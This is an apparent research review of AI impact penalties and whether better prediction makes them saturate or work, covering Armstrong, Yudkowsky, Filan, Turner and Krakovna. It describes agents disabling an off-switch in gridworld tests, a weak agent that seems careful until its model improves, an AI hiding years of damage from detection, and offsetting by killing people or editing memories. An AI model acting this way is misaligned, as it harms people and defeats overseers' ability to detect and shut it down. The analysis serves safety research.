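Another objection is that the approach confuses what the agent knows with what it does to the world. For example, it might count releasing poison into a river as low impact if the agent doesn't know who will drink the water. A defender can reply that the agent can foresee that people will die, and how many, without knowing who they are.

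The reply works well in a small town. Suppose that an average of 8 of its 1,000 inhabitants die in a normal year, and that the poison would kill 10 more. Each person's chance of dying rises only from 0.8% to 1.8%. But suppose the list of variables also includes whether the town has 13 or more deaths that year. If deaths are independent, so that the total follows a Poisson distribution, the probability of that is 6.4% without the poison and 90.8% with it, so R is 0.84.

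The reply fails in a large country. Among 100 million people with the same death rate, about 800,000 die in a normal year, and chance alone moves the total by about 900 in either direction. Ten more deaths change the probability of exceeding any given total by at most 0.0045. Real death rates also vary with flu and hot summers, which makes the difference even smaller. The penalty therefore almost vanishes, even though the poison kills as many people as it did in the town.

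Another measure in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper avoids this. The designer collects a large set of utility functions, meant to cover whatever people might care about, and the AI estimates how much each one's expected value differs depending on whether the AI is on. The penalty is the largest of these differences. For a utility function that subtracts 1 for each death, the poison makes a difference of 10 in both the town and the country. So the defender's reply holds if the penalty compares expected totals, but often fails if it compares the probabilities of noisy totals.

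Expected totals don't help when the agent moves harm from one place to another. If it diverts a storm from one town to another of the same size, the expected damage stays the same, but people lose roofs they would otherwise have kept. Forecasts also don't help with a poison that the agent doesn't suspect. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that the liquid is toxic, its penalty in the small town is 0.3 × 0.84, or about 0.25, which may be enough to stop it. If it is sure that the liquid is harmless, the penalty is 0 and gives no protection unless the agent learns more.

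### What an ideal detective could find

Armstrong and Levinstein's other proposal, the undetectability measure, depends less on the agent's own ignorance. If no evidence available today can settle whether a certain person lived in London in the 19th century, that person probably had very little impact. In the same way, an AI has low impact if nobody could tell from the state of the world in, say, 50 years whether it had ever been on.

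The AI itself has to judge this in advance. It has a probability estimator P′, which is limited like any real reasoner, and P is the same estimator with unlimited computing power. P′ can't reproduce the calculations of P, but it can make reasonable guesses about what P would conclude. With X again for the event that the AI comes on, b for background information about the world from before then, g for an event in the future slice, and E′ for an expectation that the AI calculates with P′, the penalty is

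R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

With the undetectability measure, the penalty's target largely stays fixed as the agent improves. Learning moves the agent's estimates towards that target and doesn't make its penalties larger on average. If the ordinary cook is certain that P could work out which way breakfast sways any voter, the cook's penalty is 0.0001 × 0.98 = 0.000098, because it still doesn't know whether this vote decides the election. If the cook later becomes an expert, the penalty rises to 0.98 for one breakfast in 10,000 and falls to 0 for the rest, so the average is still 0.000098. Under coarse-graining, the same learning raises the average penalty from 0.000001 to 0.000098.

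The answer is fixed only if b and P are. If the designer lets b grow as the AI learns more about the past, P has more to work with and can detect more. P is also the unlimited version of P′, so giving P′ more computing time leaves P alone, but giving it different starting assumptions creates a different P. (Armstrong and Levinstein worry, too, that the AI might modify P′ itself.)

A more immediate difficulty is that an ideal detective with complete data might always find the AI, however careful it was. *Reduced impact AI*, Armstrong's earlier version of the idea from 2013, dealt with this by adding slight noise to the data about the future. In a deterministic universe, he wrote, this noise is the only thing that stops P from giving perfect knowledge of the past. It also lets the designer decide how faint a trace can be and still count, whatever the agent's abilities.

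The later paper instead feeds P a random share ρ of the data and defines R as the smallest share at which P can tell the difference, meaning that the expected ratio of the two probabilities, one way or the other, exceeds 10. This R has the wrong sign for a penalty. Suppose that each trace the AI leaves doubles the ratio when P comes across it. With t traces, the expected ratio is (1 + ρ)ᵗ, which passes 10 at these shares:

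| Traces left by the AI | Share of data needed (ρ) | 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.0023 | 434 |

If the designer subtracts ρ directly from the objective, the careful AI's penalty is over 300 times as large as that of the AI that left traces everywhere. The penalty has to use something like 1/ρ instead. Using 1 − ρ would also reverse the order, but it can't exceed 1, and Armstrong and Levinstein want R to have no upper limit. An AI that leaves three traces or fewer never reaches a ratio of 10, so the designer would have to set its penalty to 0 separately. The 2013 version doesn't need this correction because its penalty is the expected ratio itself, which is 1 when the future contains no evidence of the AI and rises as the evidence builds up.

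Neither version counts harm that leaves no evidence. A commenter on *Reduced impact AI* suggested that an AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year putting everything back. To hide what it had done, it would have to recreate whole societies with false memories and replace the light that had already travelled into space. Armstrong proposed using more precise data about regions far from Earth, which would make the cover-up even harder. This argument works for the conquest of a planet, but not for a lonely Londoner whom an AI makes miserable for a year in 1850 and who dies without leaving a record.

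## The view that better prediction makes the penalty idle or paralysing

A penalty that counts only foreseeable effects stays small because the agent can't foresee most of what it causes, but a penalty on everything the agent affects isn't limited in this way. In *Low impact*, an article on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that such a penalty could work while the agent is weak and fail once the agent understands the world better.

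The obvious definition of low impact is to affect as few variables as possible. A weak agent's model contains few causal links, so moving a box affects only the box, the floor and perhaps a vase, and the agent can find plans that leave nearly everything else alone. In real physics, twitching a thumb moves atoms whose gravity eventually pulls very slightly on atoms across the galaxy. An agent that learns this will conclude that any action affects everything in its future light cone, the region that a signal travelling at the speed of light could reach. Every action except the null action then gets the same maximal penalty, so the penalty can't be used to distinguish careful plans from reckless ones. This condition is called saturation.

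The timing makes this dangerous. The weak agent is careful, so designers who test it see careful behaviour and may deploy it. The better model might come later, perhaps when the agent is already too intelligent for anyone to shut down. Yudkowsky calls this a treacherous context change. The agent follows the same rule throughout and only its beliefs about the world change, so it doesn't have to deceive anybody.

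### One improvement, two failures

Suppose an agent can do nothing, carry out a tidy plan or carry out a ruinous one, with task values of 0, 0.8 and 1. While the agent's model is simple, the penalties for these options are 0, 0.1 and 0.9. After the model improves, they are 0, 1 and 1. The table shows each option's score, which is the task value minus μ times the penalty, for two values of the penalty weight μ.

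| Option | μ = 0.5, early | μ = 0.5, later | μ = 1.2, early | μ = 1.2, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy plan | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.68 | −0.4 |
| Ruinous plan | 0.55 | 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.2 |

At first the agent picks the tidy plan with either weight, so tests at this stage won't distinguish the two designs. Once its predictions improve, the agent with the lower weight switches to the ruinous plan, and the agent with the higher weight stops doing anything. No other weight would help, because the two plans then incur equal penalties and the ruinous plan always beats the tidy one by 0.2. The agent therefore chooses the ruinous plan if μ is below 1 and does nothing if μ is above 1.

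The natural response to a paralysed agent is to lower the penalty's weight, μ, until the agent does something. With the early penalties, this is sensible. As μ comes down from a high value, the tidy plan becomes worthwhile at 8, and the ruinous plan doesn't overtake it until 0.25. With the later penalties, the first plan the agent accepts is the ruinous one, as soon as μ drops below 1. Paralysis may therefore not be the better failure, even though nothing gets broken while it lasts and somebody will notice that the agent is useless.

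Partial saturation can also cause this. If the ruinous plan's penalty stays at 1 while the tidy plan's penalty gradually rises, the agent with μ at 0.5 switches to the ruinous plan when the tidy plan's penalty passes 0.6, and the agent with μ at 1.2 does nothing when it passes 0.67. Above 0.8, no value of μ makes the agent choose the tidy plan.

A more imaginative agent can also be paralysed by very unlikely disasters. *Low impact* mentions a proposed penalty containing a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero in some imaginable universes. Suppose an agent thinks of a scenario that a weaker agent would have missed, with a probability of one in a trillion and a penalty of a quadrillion. This adds 1,000 to the expected penalty of any plan that might lead to the scenario. The agent would then do nothing, or, if inaction carries some of the same risk, spend all its effort on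 making the scenario even less likely. To avoid this, Yudkowsky requires that the penalty not grow faster than the probability shrinks. A cap would achieve that, but Armstrong and Levinstein deliberately leave their penalty uncapped.

### If the weather is going to change anyway

Saturation can also come from chaos, where tiny differences soon grow into large ones. If opening a window eventually moves every air molecule in the atmosphere, then causing a hurricane on purpose doesn't move them any further. A penalty on the movement of air would then not deter an agent from steering the air to suit its goal.

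Daniel Filan turned this into a test in *test cases for impact regularisation methods*, which lists situations and the behaviour one would want from a low-impact system in each. In Chaotic Hurricanes, an AI has to cool a data centre. Almost anything it does will cause some hurricanes and prevent others, leaving the total roughly unchanged. If it cools the data centre normally, the new hurricanes hit uninhabited land of little economic value. It could instead engulf industrial nations in hurricanes to stop them emitting the greenhouse gases that make the data centre hard to cool. Filan wants the AI to cool the data centre normally.

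A penalty on the number of hurricanes fails this test because even the attack on the industrial nations doesn't change the number, so it gets no penalty. A penalty that compares each hurricane's path with the path it would otherwise have taken also fails, because normal cooling gets about the same large penalty as the attack. A penalty on the difference between two forecasts can distinguish the plans, but only while the agent can't predict where normal cooling will send the hurricanes. As with the diverted storm, better forecasts would raise the penalty for normal cooling.

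A contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* saw a dilemma here. If the penalty ignores butterfly effects, the agent may have a reason to cause them deliberately. The easiest solution they could see was to limit how well the agent can model the effects of its actions, which would also make the agent less useful.

### Holding the world still

If the penalty compares the world with the inaction world, an agent can also reduce it by taking control of everything outside its task that would otherwise diverge and pushing it back onto the course predicted for inaction. Yudkowsky raised an objection of this kind about nanotechnology in 2012, and *Low impact* gives more examples. An AI might alter its programmers so that they act as they would have if it had ignored its task, or spread across galaxies to keep everything there on its expected course.

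Adding a fourth option to the table shows why this could be attractive. The option combines the tidy plan with machinery that returns the weather to its predicted course. If the measure covers the weather but misses the machinery, the penalty might fall from 1 back to 0.1. The option then scores 0.75 with μ at 0.5 and 0.68 with μ at 1.2, more than any other option in the later columns. Christiano's answer is that the agent can always do nothing and so won't accept a large penalty, but this works only if the measure reliably penalises the machinery itself. An agent that predicts poorly couldn't carry out the fourth option, because it wouldn't know what course to return the weather to.

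An agent that plans across several tasks has a further reason to control the weather. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI paints cars using tiny machines that also quietly build a weather-control system. The first task disturbs the weather anyway, so if the penalty is already saturated, building the system adds nothing to it. Once the system is running, later actions no longer disturb the weather, so their penalties are low again.

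Suppose there are ten such tasks, μ is 1.2, and weather control restores the early penalties from the second task onward. An agent that never acts scores 0, while one that carries out the tidy plan each time and builds the system during the first task scores −0.4 + 9 × 0.68 = 5.72. It would do slightly better, at 5.92, by choosing the ruinous plan for the first task. So an agent that a saturated penalty would paralyse on a single task may still act when it has ten. The stepwise inaction baseline doesn't remove this incentive, because it compares each later action with doing nothing in a world where the weather is already under control.

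Offsetting gets worse with better prediction for a similar reason. An AI that cures cancer but is penalised for changing the death rate could kill enough people to keep the rate constant. A weak agent might be unable to hide that a car is now pink, but a stronger one might find a way to edit the owner's brain. In Filan's version, Pink Car, the owner notices the new colour and posts about it, which changes many computers and many people's memories. An AI that has to keep the world as close as possible to how it would have been had the AI done nothing would rather trick the owner into not noticing.

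A good forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing can also make the penalty disappear without any saturation. Yudkowsky credits Armstrong with the case of two AIs that share a task, each of which would finish it alone if the other stopped. Each AI predicts that the world would turn out much the same without it, so its penalty is close to 0, however much the two do together. An agent with enough foresight might build its own backup to lower its penalty in this way.

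### Measuring how much, and of what

The thumb argument defeats a penalty that asks only whether a variable has changed. A graded measure asks by how much. *Low impact* considers adding up how far the agent expects every atom to move relative to its expected position under the null action. A thumb's pull on a distant atom then counts for practically nothing, and an explosion still counts for a lot. (If the agent's physics later replaces atoms with quarks, somebody has to translate the measure, which is a separate problem.)

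Grading alone doesn't solve the problem of chaos. Once two versions of the atmosphere have fully diverged, their molecules are as far apart as those on any two unrelated days. In Filan's companion test, Chaotic Weather, the AI can cool its data centre by starting an ice age, which disturbs the positions of air molecules as much as normal cooling does. He suggests, among other solutions, measuring the average momentum of the air in each region and ignoring individual molecules. Average temperatures would also distinguish the two plans, because an ice age lowers them drastically and an ordinary cooling system hardly changes them.

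A worldwide average number of hurricanes would miss an attack that only moves them, while averages for each country could reveal it. Which averages to include depends on what people care about, but Yudkowsky hoped a low-impact measure would avoid most such judgements.

Measures based on what the agent can still achieve avoid some of this. In a chaotic world, every action leads to a different set of exact physical states, so no action is fully reversible. But the same contributor to *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* argued that an agent can still preserve options. Breaking a vase makes an auxiliary reward for intact vases harder to get, however the air molecules move, while opening a window hardly affects access to that reward. The contributor expected chaos not to be a problem if designers could choose rewards that don't depend mainly on irrelevant details. That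 condition is demanding, since random rewards defined on exact physical states would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules.

### How far ahead a forecast can reach

The other main reply is that physics limits foresight, so a penalty on forecasts may never saturate. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e₀ and doubles every T days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. It then remains useful for

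t = T × log₂(E/e₀)

Making the initial error ten times smaller adds log₂10, or about 3.3, doubling times to how far ahead an agent can predict. If the error doubles every two days, that's 6.6 extra days. Making the error a million times smaller adds only 19.9 doubling times, or about 40 days. An agent would therefore need to measure far more precisely to extend its predictions by a modest amount.

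The gain seems to be smaller in the atmosphere, because very small errors grow faster than large ones. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a detailed physics-based weather model five times from starting conditions that differed by a thousandth of the uncertainty in current weather data. They measured how far the runs separated by the variance of the wind across them. This variance started at a millionth of its usual level, because variance is a squared quantity.

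In ordinary forecasts, this variance doubles about once a day, and at that rate a millionfold reduction would extend the forecast by 20 days. In the simulation, the variance grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. That left only a factor of ten of the original advantage, so the much better starting data would extend the forecast by roughly four days at most. The usual estimate that weather becomes unpredictable after about two weeks, however good the data are, is based on simulations of this kind.

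If that estimate is right, an agent forecasting beyond the limit must rely on long-run averages, which are nearly the same whether or not it opens a window. A penalty based on those forecasts therefore stays low for ordinary actions. The limit also makes it hard to aim a hurricane with one tiny push a month in advance. An agent could still steer the weather with a push every few days, but the penalty would count the foreseeable effects of each push.

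Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the initial conditions given to GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecast fitted the already known weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In a smaller set of runs with higher numerical precision, practically useful skill lasted 27.5 days.

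An agent couldn't use this method to forecast a month ahead, because the method needs to know the outcome. When Vonich and Hakim put the same adjusted conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, after four days. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from correcting GraphCast's own errors. GraphCast's grid is also too coarse to include the small storms that make tiny errors grow fastest.

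Even if there were a firm limit on forecasts, a penalty on the expected distance between the two worlds would still saturate, because it doesn't depend on knowing where a hurricane will go. So would a penalty that counts affected variables. The limit is also for weather forecasts, and no comparable limit has been measured for technology, markets or individual people.

### Forecasters that miss the butterfly effect

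Selz and Craig's experiment is close to a calculation of the second kind of penalty. One run can represent the world in which the agent does nothing, and another the world after a very small action. The distance between the two runs is the impact. A model that doesn't reproduce the butterfly effect will underestimate that distance.

Selz and Craig repeated the experiment with six AI weather models, and none of them reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. In some, including Pangu-Weather, the runs at first separated at about the slow rate seen in ordinary forecasts, or even moved slightly closer together. At that rate, the variance grows by a factor of about 1.4 in 12 hours, compared with 100,000 in the physics-based model. An agent that used such a model to compute its penalty would underestimate the divergence by a factor of tens of thousands. After about two days, the runs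 separated at a similar rate in all the models, so the gap wouldn't close soon.

In other AI models, numerical noise made the runs separate faster. The differences were spread fairly evenly instead of starting in areas of heavy rain, and in two models the fast growth vanished when Selz and Craig used a different type of processor. GraphCast's differences became about five times smaller. A penalty based on these models could therefore change with the hardware, even if the model and the action stayed the same.

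Newer models that generate many possible forecasts have some of the same problems. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. In all four, the spread between forecasts moved to larger scales over time, as it should, but the models had difficulty reproducing its rapid early growth at small scales. NeuralGCM-ENS began with less than a tenth of the expected spread at scales of about 400 kilometres, and its spread there remained too small.

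More accurate forecasters may be more likely to miss the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing effect to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They first tested this in a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Neural networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, predicted those variables well but missed the butterfly effect. Networks with the same design trained on the full data showed growth resembling the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

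Hassanzadeh and colleagues then compared four published versions of Pangu-Weather that advance in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, small differences grew slowly and the forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, small differences grew quickly, much as in the butterfly effect, and the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. They don't claim that this is the real effect, since even the hourly data leave out a lot of physics. Their explanation is that a model trained on coarse data learns how small processes affect the weather on average, without the fast-growing errors that come from simulating them.

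This weakens one step of Yudkowsky's argument. He expects that in a more capable agent's model, more things will affect each other. But developers who want accurate weather forecasts have a reason to choose a model in which small actions have less effect. An agent that used the 24-hour version would forecast better than one that used the hourly version, yet its penalty would be further from saturation.

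How much protection this gives depends on which of the agent's beliefs its designers use to compute the penalty. If they use only the weather model, opening a window will look almost harmless. But a general-purpose agent has probably also learned from ordinary text that tiny disturbances change the weather. If the designers use everything the agent believes, it already knows that the weather will differ between the world where it opens the window and the world where it doesn't. A penalty on the expected distance between those worlds can then saturate without any improvement in the agent's forecasts.

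## The view that better prediction is what makes the penalty work

Yudkowsky's argument is about agents that foresee too much, but some of the clearest failures in experiments have come from agents that foresaw too little and so were not penalized for damage they were about to do. Turner and colleagues traced one such failure to a forecast that stopped too early, and a longer forecast fixed it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found that their agent caused more side effects when it had only rough estimates of what it could still achieve, and they proposed improving the estimates. Neither group argues for a general rule, but their work implies that a penalty leaves out any harm the agent's model fails to predict, so improving the model should make the penalty cover more of the harm.

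Turner and colleagues give a hypothetical example from a factory. An agent learns to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets. Its designers later give it a more ambitious task and compute its penalty from the values it learned for the first three tasks. Each skill it learned extends the penalty to more side effects, so the agent is now penalized for altering vases, making messes and interfering with the equipment, although nobody wrote a list of forbidden damage.

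Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives this a more formal basis by describing the side-effects problem as a game between a person and an AI. The AI has to act before the person tells it its real objective, so its best strategy is to keep its expected performance high across all the objectives the person might plausibly name. An impact penalty then estimates how much the AI's actions will reduce its performance once it learns the real objective. That loss exists whether or not the AI notices it, so a more accurate estimate makes a better penalty.

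There is also a partial answer to the worry about saturation. In their later paper on the game SafeLife, Turner and colleagues consider two states that the agent can move between with certainty, in at most k steps either way. If an auxiliary reward pays between 0 and 1 per step, the attainable utility of the two states differs by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.996, an effect that the agent can undo in three steps changes attainable utility by less than 3, while an irreversible effect can change it by up to 250. So an agent with accurate value estimates would give only small penalties to anything it can easily undo. But the proof of the smaller bound requires the agent to return to exactly the same state. If the state includes every air molecule, the agent can never do that, and the bound doesn't apply.

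Another objection is that the agent may accurately predict the wrong thing. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that penalties based on future tasks or attainable utility protect the agent's own options. Suppose a robot locks a family out of a room but can still enter it. The robot's options hardly change, so the penalty is close to 0 and would stay close to 0 if the robot forecast those options more accurately.

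### What the convergence theorem covers

The convergence theorem in *Conservative Agency* is the formal result closest to the optimistic view. Its proof starts from the standard result that Q-learning, the agent's trial-and-error learning method, eventually finds the true Q-values. With n auxiliary rewards, if every Q-value is within ε/(2n) of its final value, then the penalty is within ε of its final value. The penalty divided by its scale and the agent's values for the full objective also converge.

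The proof also shows that, with 30 auxiliary rewards, the penalty is guaranteed to be within 0.1 of its final value only if every Q-value is within about 0.0017 of its final value. Errors can also build up over time. With γ at 0.996, an error of 0.001 in the full objective at each step can add up to 0.25 in the agent's long-run values, a quarter of what it earns for reaching its goal. Both figures are worst cases, and errors often partly cancel.

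The theorem also assumes that the set of states stays the same. If a robot learns to tell cracked vases from sound ones, it has split some of its old states in two, and the proof doesn't cover that change. An agent whose understanding of the world grows would make such changes all the time. (The proof also requires a learning rate that shrinks over time. The experiments used a constant rate of 1, which is harmless in small worlds where an action always has the same result.)

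More importantly, the penalty converges to whatever its formula gives when the Q-values are perfect, and that can be far from the actual harm.

### An off-switch two steps away

The agent with two time steps in which to disable its off-switch shows how far. Its penalty for doing so in the first step was only 1, against 250 in a comparison with actual shutdown. The 1 is the cost of a short delay. Turner and colleagues value disabling the switch immediately at 250 and waiting one step at 0.996 × 250 = 249. (They count the first step as earning nothing. If the agent earns its point while it waits, both choices are worth 250 and the penalty is 0.)

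More training can't correct the penalty of 1, because both Q-values in the comparison are already exact. The same formula would work one step later, because doing nothing would then lead straight to shutdown and the penalty for disabling the switch would be about 250. The agent avoids that larger penalty by disabling the switch in the first step.

Turner and colleagues tested this in one of five gridworlds, which are small worlds made of squares. Each had one side effect to avoid:

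- pushing a crate into a corner
- bumping into a person
- disabling the off-switch
- putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt
- stopping a pallet on its way to a person

The model-free agent, which has no rollouts, failed only the off-switch test. The planning agent, with its perfect model and rollouts, passed all five.

This is a fairly clean comparison, because the planner reused the auxiliary Q-values that the model-free agent had learned. Its advantage was that it could forecast where acting and staying idle would lead. (It also chose its actions by planning instead of trial and error.)

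A rough calculation shows why the forecast made such a difference. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, but it also ends the episode, so the agent can't earn any more auxiliary reward. The penalty for reaching the goal therefore equals the whole scale, which subtracts μ, or 0.67 by default, from the agent's total. If the scale is about 250, disabling the switch subtracts only another 0.67 × 1/250, or about 0.003, from the model-free agent's total. It finishes with about 0.33, which is better than the 0 it gets by waiting for shutdown. The planner would lose 0.67 for disabling the switch and another 0.67 for reaching the goal, finishing with −0.34, so it leaves the switch alone. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when μ was above 1 because the penalty for reaching the goal is then larger than the reward, so the agent has no reason to stay on.

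But a perfect model wasn't enough. Five of the agents in this comparison had one, and four of those failed at least one test. The agent that used the starting state as its baseline disabled the switch and stopped the pallet. The agent with the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. The agent that counted only losses disabled the switch, and the relative reachability agent failed both the switch and the vase tests. Turner and colleagues attribute these failures to the choice of baseline and deviation measure.

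### Preparing for an unknown next task

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper turns the penalty into a reward for staying able to do future tasks. The agent imagines that after its current task it will have to reach another state in the same environment, drawn at random from all possible states. This future task is worth γᴺ if the agent would need N steps to reach that state, and 0 if it can never reach it. If the agent breaks a vase, every future task that needs the vase is worth 0.

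The agent could increase this reward by preventing other people from using things, such as the sushi on the conveyor belt. To remove that incentive, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets reward for a future task only when both agents have reached its goal. If the real agent needs N steps and the imaginary one needs N′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of N and N′. The real agent therefore gains nothing by reaching the goal sooner than the imaginary agent, but loses reward by reaching it later. The method is thus a form of impact penalty, and when nothing in the environment is random, it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

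The agents predicted the effects of the null action from their own experience of doing nothing, without a ready-made model. Wherever they had never tried doing nothing, they assumed that nothing would change. The results were similar to those with an exact model.

This is weak evidence that a crude forecast of inaction is good enough, because the test was easy. The environments were the sushi restaurant, a room with a vase, a room with a box, and two versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Only the restaurant contains anything that moves by itself, so "nothing changes" is the correct forecast in the other four. The result therefore depends on one conveyor belt, and the agent had 50,000 training episodes in which to try standing still beside it. An agent that had never stood still there would expect the sushi to stay on the belt, so it would have a reason to keep the sushi from the customer.

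Krakovna and colleagues also compared exact values for the future tasks with a small neural network's estimates. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode.

| Environment | No future-task reward | Exact values | Estimated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Sokoban, three boxes | 3 | ran out of memory | 1.04 |

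Even rough estimates prevented most of the damage, but they worked less well in the harder environments. In the vase room, the agent with estimated values caused 12% of the side effects of an agent without the reward. In the three-box puzzle, it caused 35%.

The two kinds of agent differed in more than accuracy. The exact agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and the others used 0.95, so a future task ten steps away was worth 0.90 to the exact agents and 0.60 to the others. The others therefore lost less by destroying the chance to do that task, unless the weight on future tasks made up for the difference. Krakovna and colleagues chose that weight separately for each agent, and in the two-box puzzle the exact agents also trained for ten times as many episodes. Some of the gap in the table may come from these differences.

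In the sushi restaurant, more accurate values reduced interference when the design included the imaginary second agent, but increased it when the design did not. With the second agent in place, exact values led to no interference, while estimated values led to interference in about 5% of episodes. Without it, the design rewards interference, and the agent took the sushi every time with exact values and 64% of the time with estimated values.

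Better forecasts can remove one remaining reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They want the agent to let this happen when it was going to happen anyway, and to leave the vase alone otherwise. But their formula treats the chances in the two worlds as independent. Ignoring discounting, a future task that needs the vase is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the agent does nothing, and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it guards the vase. The agent gains 0.09 by getting in the person's way. If the vase would survive with probability q, the gain is

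q − q² = q(1 − q)

The gain from interfering is largest when the agent has no idea what will happen (q = 0.5) and 0 when it knows for certain. A better forecast moves q towards 0 or 1, so on average it reduces this gain. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to use the same random events in both worlds, but they don't see how to do that outside a simulator.

With the stepwise baseline, a robot that leaves the front door open has no reason to close it, even if it predicts perfectly that the wind will break the vase. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing instead with a world where the robot has done nothing since the start. The vase is whole in that world, so closing the door makes the outcomes match. This baseline brings back the problem of offsetting, and they suggest fixing that by rewarding the agent for every step in which its task remains done. An agent whose task is to save a vase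 from the conveyor belt would then lose reward by putting it back.

### Learned values in a larger world

The gridworlds in *Conservative Agency* have dozens of states. SafeLife has billions, and some of its patterns change by themselves, so Turner and colleagues couldn't calculate exact values there. They first trained a network on 100,000 steps of random movement to compress each view of the game to a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for that reward. They then froze the Q-network and trained the agent on its actual task for about 3.9 million steps, gradually raising the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

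They measured side effects by comparing the green patterns at the end of each episode with what the patterns would have become without the agent. In an easy task that involved building patterns, the penalised agent caused 27.8% as many side effects as an agent without a penalty. The figure was 63% in a version with more green cells to disturb and 39% in one where new cells kept appearing at random. In a fourth task, which involved removing red cells, it was about three quarters.

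The agent used no rollouts and compared its Q-values only one step ahead. Because its discount factor was 0.97, those values could still reflect effects dozens of steps later, so a penalty in this game could be useful without an explicit forecast of prolonged inaction. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent's Q-values may not reflect effects far away from it. The SafeLife agent saw only a 25-by-25-square window, so the penalty could easily miss damage outside it.

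They also tried a penalty that needs no forecast and counts how many cells differ from the starting state. Where the patterns stayed still, this usually prevented more side effects than attainable utility did, though the agent often did worse at its task. Where new cells kept appearing, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, while the agent with learned values earned 11% more than the unpenalised agent. Prediction was most useful in the environment that changed by itself, which fits the case for better forecasts.

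The link between more detailed, harder-to-learn rewards and side effects is less certain. Turner and colleagues judged how hard a reward was to learn by how steeply its learning curve rose, since the rewards weren't comparable between runs. They didn't measure the errors in the Q-values. The results also varied a lot with the randomly generated levels. With the default settings on the same easy task, the figure was 27.8% here but "just over half" in their tests of different settings, which used different levels.

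In the small gridworlds, using more auxiliary rewards reduced side effects, and five were enough, but in SafeLife a single reward worked well and more than two worked poorly. This difference remains unexplained. Averaging over more rewards doesn't remove the penalty that random errors add to harmless actions, but that doesn't explain why more rewards would make the results worse. Turner and colleagues hoped that researchers would find the reason by studying what the Q-networks had learned.

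We can learn little from these experiments about how one agent's penalty changes as the agent becomes much more capable. The SafeLife agent improved at its task while the values behind its penalty stayed frozen. The other studies mostly compared different agents at the end of training, and they varied the quality of the value estimates more often than the quality of the forecasts. To test this directly, researchers could save copies of one agent at several stages of training, have each copy compute its penalty for the same actions, and use a simulator to measure how much damage those actions do.

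### Agents that imagine their own side effects

More recent work has mostly looked at whether agents know what their actions will do. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, the agent keeps updating its auxiliary values while it learns its task, so the penalty and the agent improve together. The agent has to reach a goal on a small grid with large water vats that it can smash. Some grids also have a person trapped in a vat, a scenario taken from a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a vat to save a drowning child.

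In the simplest grid, the penalty raised the share of vats that survived from 4% to more than 99%. When there was a person inside the vat, the agent without a penalty rescued them in about 99% of episodes, but only because the vat was in its way. The penalised agent almost never rescued them. It correctly predicted that a rescue would destroy the vat, and the penalty counted that as damage like any other. Adding a separate reward for improving the trapped person's situation brought rescues back to more than 99%. The results cover vats and rescues on six small grids and don't show how the penalty for a given action changed during training.

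The way this agent learns could also make its penalty too lenient. When it updates an auxiliary value, it keeps the higher of the old and new estimates. That works if an action always has the same result. But suppose carrying a vat breaks it half the time. After one lucky attempt, the agent values carrying the vat as though it never breaks, and the penalty drops to 0. Later breakages can't lower the estimate, so the penalty would become less accurate with experience.

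Language-model agents, which carry out tasks by writing commands or using software tools, can learn about side effects from their own mistakes. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains them to predict the results of their actions, such as the error message that follows an invalid date on a flight-booking site. The agent uses the same network parameters to make these predictions and to choose its actions. The training encourages the agent to learn common side effects, but being able to predict a side effect doesn't by itself give it a reason to avoid one.

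Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, found that knowledge of tools' effects made little difference in small language models. They trained a model on office tasks and tested it on 547 online-shopping tasks with unfamiliar tools. Training raised its success rate from 74% to 83%, but the number of times it paid, cancelled or refunded without asking also rose, from 7 to 24. They then trained another version with each tool's effects written into its description, and changed some tool names so that the model couldn't rely on them. That version acted without asking 19 times, which wasn't a statistically significant improvement.

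Better information helped more in Wang's (2026) experiment in *Callability Is Not Operability*. When a payment request goes through but the reply is lost, an agent sees only a timeout and may try again, sending the payment twice. Wang kept the language models and tasks the same and changed only the tools, making them deal explicitly with the effects of each request. This reduced duplicate effects by 56.9 percentage points and unsafe changes by 50.0. Part of the improvement came from tools that made repeated requests harmless, so the agents may not have understood their effects any better.

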